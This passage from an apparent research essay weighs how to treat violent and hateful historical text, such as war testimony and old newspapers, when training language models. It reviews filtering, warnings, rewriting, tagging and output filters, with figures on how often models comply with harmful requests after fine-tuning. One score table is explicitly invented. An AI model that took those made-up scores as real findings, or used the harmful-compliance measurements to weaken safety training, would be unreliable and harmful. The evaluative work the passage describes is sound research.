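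Ten thousand passages are far too few to train a language model from scratch, so the team would probably continue training an existing open model. Its original training data may already cover the famous events of the war, so the team should question the model beforehand and build the test around events it cannot yet answer questions about. Alternatively, the team could train a small model on a larger corpus, after removing every mention of the test events from the rest of the text. Rathi and Radford found that their smaller models did too poorly on exam questions to show any effect, so they measured how well those models predicted unseen text. The team may need to use the same measure for a small model.

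Historians should write the questions from the full collection before anyone trains a model. One set should cover facts that appear only in the passages the filter removed, and another should cover other events in the same war. A third set on general knowledge would show whether the model had become worse overall. Multiple-choice questions with four options avoid the problem of a model that scores well by always answering "no". These invented results show how to interpret the scores:

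| Questions about | Full | Random within each type | Filtered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Events in the removed passages | 62% | 52% | 31% |
| Other events in the same war | 64% | 59% | 61% |
| General knowledge | 70% | 70% | 70% |

On events in the removed passages, the filtered model scores 31 points lower than the full one. Removing the same amount of testimony at random lowers the score by 10 points, so the choice of passages accounts for the other 21. The filtered model's score is also close to 25%, the score expected from guessing. On other events, it scores 2 points higher than the model trained with random removals. This may be because the filter kept more of the passages about those events, but the difference could also be chance, since each set has 400 questions and each score has a margin of error of about 5 points either way.

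The margin of error covers only the variation that comes from the choice of questions. Two models trained on identical data can also differ, so the team should train each version several times with different random starting points. Li and colleagues trained each of theirs twice, which gives only a rough idea of the variation.

If the team then trains the models to follow instructions, it should use the same method for all of them and test them before and after. A gap that appears only afterwards would involve the later training as well as the missing passages. The team should also set tasks other than short-answer questions. Asking the models to write a museum label would show whether the filtered model omits the perpetrators more often, and giving them propaganda texts to assess would show whether it is worse at recognising hatred.

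The test should measure the benefits of filtering as carefully as the losses. The team could count how often each model produces hateful text, includes unrequested graphic detail, or repeats details that identify a witness. If the filtered model is no better than the random control on these measures, the developer has removed the accounts for no benefit. If it is much better, the team could try a filter that removes only texts endorsing violence and see how much of the benefit remains.

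## Keeping the passages: warnings, rewriting and unfiltered corpora

Even a filter aimed only at texts that endorse violence will remove some that merely depict it. A project can avoid that loss by keeping every passage and managing the risks in another way:

| Treatment | What it preserves | What it risks | When it fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the text unchanged | The whole source | The model may repeat the prejudices or graphic detail in the text | Research that depends on the original wording |
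| Attach a warning or label | The whole source, with a note about it | The note may be wrong, or the model may imitate it | Collections that serve several kinds of user |
| Rewrite the text | The subject and some of the facts | Details disappear, and the new version misrepresents what the author wrote | Material for readers who should not see the original |
| Restrict access | The whole source, for approved users | Fewer people can check or reuse the work | Testimony that witnesses gave on conditions |
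| Filter the model's output | The whole source and what the model learned from it | The filter may block accurate answers, and some users can remove it | Public services that one organisation runs |

An archive could combine these treatments, for example by labeling its whole collection, restricting the interviews whose witnesses set conditions, and filtering the answers of a public chatbot trained on the rest.

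### Warnings and rewrites in ToxicCommons

The ToxicCommons project plans to add content warnings to passages in old books and newspapers that the Celadon classifier scores as mildly toxic, and to rewrite the most toxic ones. Arnett and colleagues prefer this to deletion because public domain text is scarce.

Llama 3.1 writes the warnings. The researchers give it definitions of the five dimensions of toxicity and ask it to explain why the passage may be toxic on cultural, ethical, legal or moral grounds. They withhold Celadon's scores so they don't influence the explanation. Llama can also answer that the passage is harmless, which provides a check on the classifier, though a weak one, because Celadon was trained on Llama's labels and may share its mistakes. The researchers keep Llama's answer in the corpus even when it describes the passage as harmless, because they expect it to help make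 the final model safer.

The researchers translated the prompt so that each warning would be in the language of its passage. English warnings on French or Polish texts would have increased the share of English in the corpus and made the model's ability to identify what needs a warning depend on English.

A warning leaves the author's words in place, so a historian can still read and quote them. But a model may learn to produce warnings itself. If thousands of survivors' accounts open with a paragraph on why the text may be toxic, a model trained on them might present testimony as something that needs an apology. A plain description would suit testimony better, such as "Survivor's account, recorded in 1985; quotes insults used by guards."

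For the most toxic passages, the prompt instructs Llama to remove all toxicity, stay as close as possible to the original style, tone and wording, and list its changes. If Llama classifies a passage as harmless, it returns the text unchanged. If a passage contains only a toxic belief, Llama rewrites all of it "in an anti-toxic manner". A 1905 pamphlet attacking a minority could therefore enter the corpus as a fabricated 1905 pamphlet defending it.

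Arnett and colleagues tested the classifier but report no results from a model trained on the treated text. Their work doesn't show whether the warnings and rewrites make a model safer, or how much historical knowledge it loses.

### What rewriting does to a document's value as evidence

Historians use a document to find out what happened, and also what its author believed and was willing to print. Suppose a newspaper reported in 1915: "Our troops cleared the vermin from the lower town on Tuesday, and forty of them will trouble us no more." A language model might rewrite this as "On Tuesday there was violence in the lower town, and forty residents lost their lives."

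The new sentence keeps the day, the place and the number of dead, but it omits the troops. A more careful version, "On Tuesday soldiers killed forty residents of the lower town", restores them but still leaves out the newspaper's approval. A historian who wants to know how the press prepared its readers for a massacre needs the original sentence. A model trained on thousands of such rewrites would learn that newspapers of the time reported massacres in neutral language.

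Describing the source would be more honest than imitating it. For example, a rewrite could read, "A 1915 newspaper reported with approval that soldiers had killed forty residents, and called the victims vermin." This keeps the facts and the newspaper's attitude, and nobody would mistake it for a text from 1915.

The scoring rule in ToxicCommons may also select the wrong documents for rewriting, since it can place a witness's account in the most toxic group because it quotes the killers' insults. A model prompted to remove every trace of toxicity would then probably delete those insults.

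A project that rewrites any passages should store the original and the new version under one identifier, mark the new version as modern, and keep a list of the changes. It should also leave rewrites out of any search tool that cites historical sources.

### Recasting harmful text with added context

The best numbers on rewriting come from modern web pages. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) scored pages from 0 (safest) to 5. They used Llama 3.1 to rewrite pages that scored 1 to 3 as educational material, such as podcasts and classroom lectures, with explanations of why the subject is sensitive. This produced more than 100 billion tokens. They turned pages that scored 4 or 5 into conversations in which an assistant declines a harmful request, and then into "moral education" articles based on those conversations.

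The researchers trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on different mixtures and measured the *attack success rate*, the share of harmful requests with which a model complies:

| Pretraining data | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| All the original web text | 38.8% |
| Only text that scored 0 | 43.8% |
| With the recast pages | 33.6% |
| With the refusals as well | 25.1% |
| With the moral education articles as well | 20.0% |
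| With warning tags as well | About 8% |

Training on only the safest text made the model less safe than training on everything. Maini and colleagues think this is because a model that has never seen harmful text doesn't learn how to respond to it. Li and colleagues similarly found, in an experiment with 4chan posts, that their models were easier to make safe after training on some toxic text.

Maini and colleagues took these measurements after fine-tuning the models on school mathematics problems, a harmless exercise that tends to weaken safety training. Before fine-tuning, every model had a rate near zero. The table therefore shows how well safety lasts when someone adapts a model, which matters most for models that anyone can download. It is much less informative about a chatbot that its developer controls.

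The warning tag is the most promising of these treatments for an archive because it doesn't change the author's sentences. The researchers inserted a special marker at random points in harmful text, with the markers making up 5% of its length. Rates of 3% and 10% worked less well. Software can remove the markers to recover the original, which is impossible with a rewrite. Timing also mattered. When the team introduced the tag only during fine-tuning, the attack success rate was about 30%. But they tested the tag only alongside the other treatments, so its effect on an otherwise untreated archive is unknown.

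The tag also gives the operator some control over the finished model. While the model writes, a program estimates how likely each possible continuation is to lead to the tag and discards the riskiest half. If the developer has tagged survivors' accounts as harmful, this would steer the model away from describing massacres. An archive could turn the steering off for historians and leave it on for the public, but not tagging the testimony would be better.

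The researchers want to preserve knowledge of events such as the Holocaust. On nine general tests, their models scored about as well as a model trained on the original text. None of the tests focuses on atrocities, however, and the paper's one historical example is not reassuring. Its original text is the caption of a postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota, which describes the positions of the three Black victims' bodies and notes that such postcards were popular souvenirs.

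Llama turned the caption into a conversation between a child and a parent. The parent calls lynching a painful part of the country's history and connects it with racism. The excerpt that Maini and colleagues print leaves out the city, the year, the number of victims and the trade in souvenirs. It also has the victims hanging from trees, though the caption doesn't mention this and the mob in Duluth hanged them from a lamp post.

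That conversation may be a reasonable way to introduce a child to the subject, but using it to replace the caption in a training corpus swaps a record of one crime for a general lesson about many. Llama's instructions make this likely because they require every sentence to be safe when read on its own. A survivor's sentence about her brother being shot while he held her hand could hardly meet that requirement without losing its content.

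### What a summary can flatten

Summarizing is a milder form of rewriting. Park and colleagues found far fewer distortions of responsibility in summaries of news articles than in stories based on those articles. But an accurate summary can still omit what a witness most needed to tell.

In 2025 Jan Burzlaff, a historian at Cornell University, tested ChatGPT on five testimonies that Holocaust survivors recorded in 1995. ScienceBlog's *Why ChatGPT Can't Handle Holocaust Stories* describes one of them, by Luisa D., who was seven when she fled into the Polish forests in 1942. When Luisa was desperately thirsty, her mother cut her own finger with a stone and spread the blood on the child's lips, but ChatGPT's summary left this out.

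Scimex's *Chat GPT overlooks heartbreaking details of the Holocaust*, a press release from the publisher of Burzlaff's article, reports his argument that language models are good at coherence and bad at contradiction, so they smooth over the breaks and silences that historians have a duty to preserve. He also expects a tool that fails on Holocaust testimony to distort subtler histories.

Five testimonies are too few to support that wider claim, and the release mentions no comparison with human-written summaries of the same length. Any short summary has to omit most of an interview, and a hurried human might have omitted the mother's act too. A longer summary, or one written from a prompt to include specific acts and sensations, might have included it.

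The example still matters for anyone who trains a model on summaries of testimony. A summary of Luisa D.'s account might mention that a family fled and suffered from thirst but omit what the mother did about it. A retention count would not detect this loss. Historians could measure it by listing the important details in a sample of testimonies before they are summarised, then counting how many remain in the summaries.

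### Newspapers that their curators left unfiltered

Several large historical datasets avoid all these problems by leaving offensive text as it is. *American Stories* (Dell, Carlson and colleagues, 2023) contains 65.6 billion tokens extracted from nearly 20 million pages of American newspapers. It keeps offensive and outdated language because removing it would make the dataset useless for studying how words and attitudes changed.

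A violence filter would put some of the most heavily covered news stories at risk. In one analysis, they grouped front-page articles into stories and identified the one with the most coverage in each year from 1885 to 1920. A war came first in eight of the 36 years, and the New Orleans lynchings came first in 1891.

Silcock, D'Amico-Wong and colleagues (2024) took the same approach in *Newswire*, which covers 2.7 million articles that news agencies such as the Associated Press sent to local papers between 1878 and 1977. They decided against a toxicity filter because it would invalidate the data for social science.

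Both teams warn about using their data to train generative models, which write text. Dell and colleagues recommend against it, yet they also list "training a historically-oriented language model" among their dataset's uses. The two statements are compatible if the warning concerns general chatbots, whose users expect modern standards, but the researchers don't make that distinction. Silcock and colleagues also include language model training among the uses of their data, but in their datasheet they urge caution about training generative models without further filtering.

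This advice leaves the decision to developers, who still have to choose a filtering rule and a tool, and may remove the accounts of lynchings anyway. But the originals remain public, so another team can apply a different filter or measure what the first one removed.

*Institutional Newspapers Pipeline* is more open to the use of its text in language models. Its August 2026 release contains 16.3 billion tokens from newspapers in the Boston Public Library's collection, published between 1795 and 1930, and was intended partly to improve training data. It keeps the material in its original form and warns readers about it in a general notice. Such a notice reaches people who read the documentation, but it has no effect on a model unless the developer adds it to the training text.

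The Boston dataset also has labels on individual articles and advertisements. Software searched each one for terms from word lists on race, ethnicity, immigration and citizenship, and recorded the matches. The team offers the matches for finding and counting material, and warns against using them to judge what a text means. A word list does much less damage here than in C4, because a mistaken match adds a misleading label instead of deleting a document.

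"Unfiltered" describes only how these teams treated offensive language, so a dataset can keep every violent passage and still leave out many of the people who experienced the violence. Dell and colleagues did not transcribe tables, so a printed table of casualties would be missing from *American Stories*. They also left out foreign-language newspapers and about 26 million articles that software classified as illegible. In *Newswire*, only 4.6% of the mentions of people whom the software could identify refer to women.

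### What models write after training on unfiltered text

Some teams have trained models on old text without making it conform to modern standards. In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 7.24 billion parameters on 54 billion tokens of English from 1700 to 1913. The filters they describe target scanning errors and traces of later periods, such as library stamps and web addresses.

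They were equally careful about fine-tuning, since a modern chat model would have brought modern language and attitudes into the training examples. They accepted an answer only if its words came from a historical source passage, apart from a short list of common words such as "the". For their larger set of examples, the historical model wrote the questions for these answers. This method could also be useful for testimony because it prevents a generator from replacing a witness's words with its own, although the generator could still leave some of them out.

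Keeping the text did not ensure that the model learned what was in it. The better of the two fine-tuned versions gave the right year and some other correct information for only 6.2% of 576 events before its cut-off date. The events came from Wikipedia's timelines, and a modern model had already answered questions about them correctly, so most were probably well known. A massacre described in a single memoir would be even harder for the model to recall, so a historian would need a search tool that retrieves the memoir, however complete the training data were.

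Luo and colleagues acknowledge that the model may produce text that people today find offensive, but they don't report how often it does so. They promise warnings and safeguards in future public releases. Kocur tried to measure how often the Polish Wieszcz-XIX models produce such text, and the results show the drawback of leaving a corpus unfiltered.

When Kocur prompted two of the models with a period phrase about Jews in Galicia, both continued it as an antisemitic newspaper column. The smaller model reproduced a hostile stereotype of the time. The larger one adopted the tone of a population study and invented statistics that contradicted each other within a few lines. Because the prompt raised the subject, the test shows that the models can produce antisemitic text, but not how often they do so without such a prompt.

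Kocur had the larger model continue openings that named no group. Of the 2,577 continuations, 320 mentioned a national, ethnic or religious group. Kocur read 32 of these and judged 3 to be prejudiced. If that proportion held for all 320, about 1.2% of all the continuations would be prejudiced, but with so few readings the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 0.4% to 3%. Even 0.4% would be a problem for a public chatbot with a million conversations a day.

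Kocur argues against suppressing this output in the models themselves, because it shows that they learned the language of their period, and researchers may want to study it. That is a good reason to release the models to historians, but the output is not a historical source, since it includes invented statistics. Someone who wants to know what Polish newspapers printed about Jews in 1890 should read the newspapers, which Kocur has also released.

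Kocur therefore distinguishes between giving documented models to researchers and offering them to the public as a chatbot. The models come with terms of use, and Kocur recommends against public interactive use without an output filter and a visible explanation of what the model is.

### Restricting access and filtering the output

Restricting access keeps a document intact and limits who can misuse it, but also limits who can check the work. HathiTrust, a large digital library, releases full texts in bulk only to users who sign an agreement. Kocur left its holdings out of the Polish corpus and points out that anyone rebuilding a corpus that included them would also need an agreement.

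Restricting access is easier to justify for testimony than for old newspapers, because witnesses may have spoken on the understanding that only researchers would hear them. The restriction also needs to cover models trained on the recordings, since a downloadable model may repeat a passage to people whom the archive would have turned away.

An output filter leaves the documents and the model unchanged, and the operator can correct the filter's mistakes without retraining the model. It works only if the operator runs the model for the user. Arnett and colleagues want safety work to begin with the data because developers cannot filter the output of a model that people download and run themselves.

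The filter also has to recognise what it should block. Kocur had five modern language models judge 301 of the Polish continuations using the same written definition of prejudice, and the strictest model reported a rate 6.3 times that of the most lenient. A public service could therefore block several times as much text depending on which model it used. Kocur relied only on the human readings.

Filters also make mistakes with accurate text. OpenAI's moderation service, for example, flagged encyclopedia articles for violence. An operator should therefore test a filter on survivors' accounts as well as on hateful text. If it blocks both, the chatbot's users lose access to the accounts just as they would if the developer had deleted them, but the operator can fix the filter later.

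### Matching the treatment to the purpose

The choice depends on what the model produces and who reads it. A classifier that sorts reports by type of event returns only a label such as "battle", so it cannot insult anyone or repeat a witness's memories to a stranger. It also needs training text that resembles real reports, because training on softened text would make it worse at classifying blunt ones.

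A historian needs the original wording and can usually judge it in context. Public users of a general chatbot have less context, which is a reason to treat propaganda carefully but a much weaker reason to remove testimony. Rewriting is most defensible in a classroom, where a teacher knows the pupils' age and can choose what they read, provided that someone compares the new version with the source and the teacher can still consult the original.

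None of these projects compared the treatments on a collection of war testimony, so the recommendations below rest partly on judgement:

| Purpose | Accounts that depict violence | Texts that endorse violence | Access and output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Historical research | Keep unchanged, with labels in a separate field | Keep unchanged, with labels in a separate field | Restrict access where witnesses set conditions; let researchers switch off output filters |
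| Conflict-event classifier | Keep unchanged | Keep unchanged, and label the author's attitude separately from the event | No output filter; limit annotators' exposure to the material |
| General chatbot | Keep unchanged where consent allows | Tag the text, or replace it with a description that adds context | Filter the output, after testing the filter on testimony |
| Classroom tool | Use excerpts and summaries that a historian has checked against the source | Describe the text, with short quotations that a teacher has chosen | Filter the output, and give teachers access to the originals |
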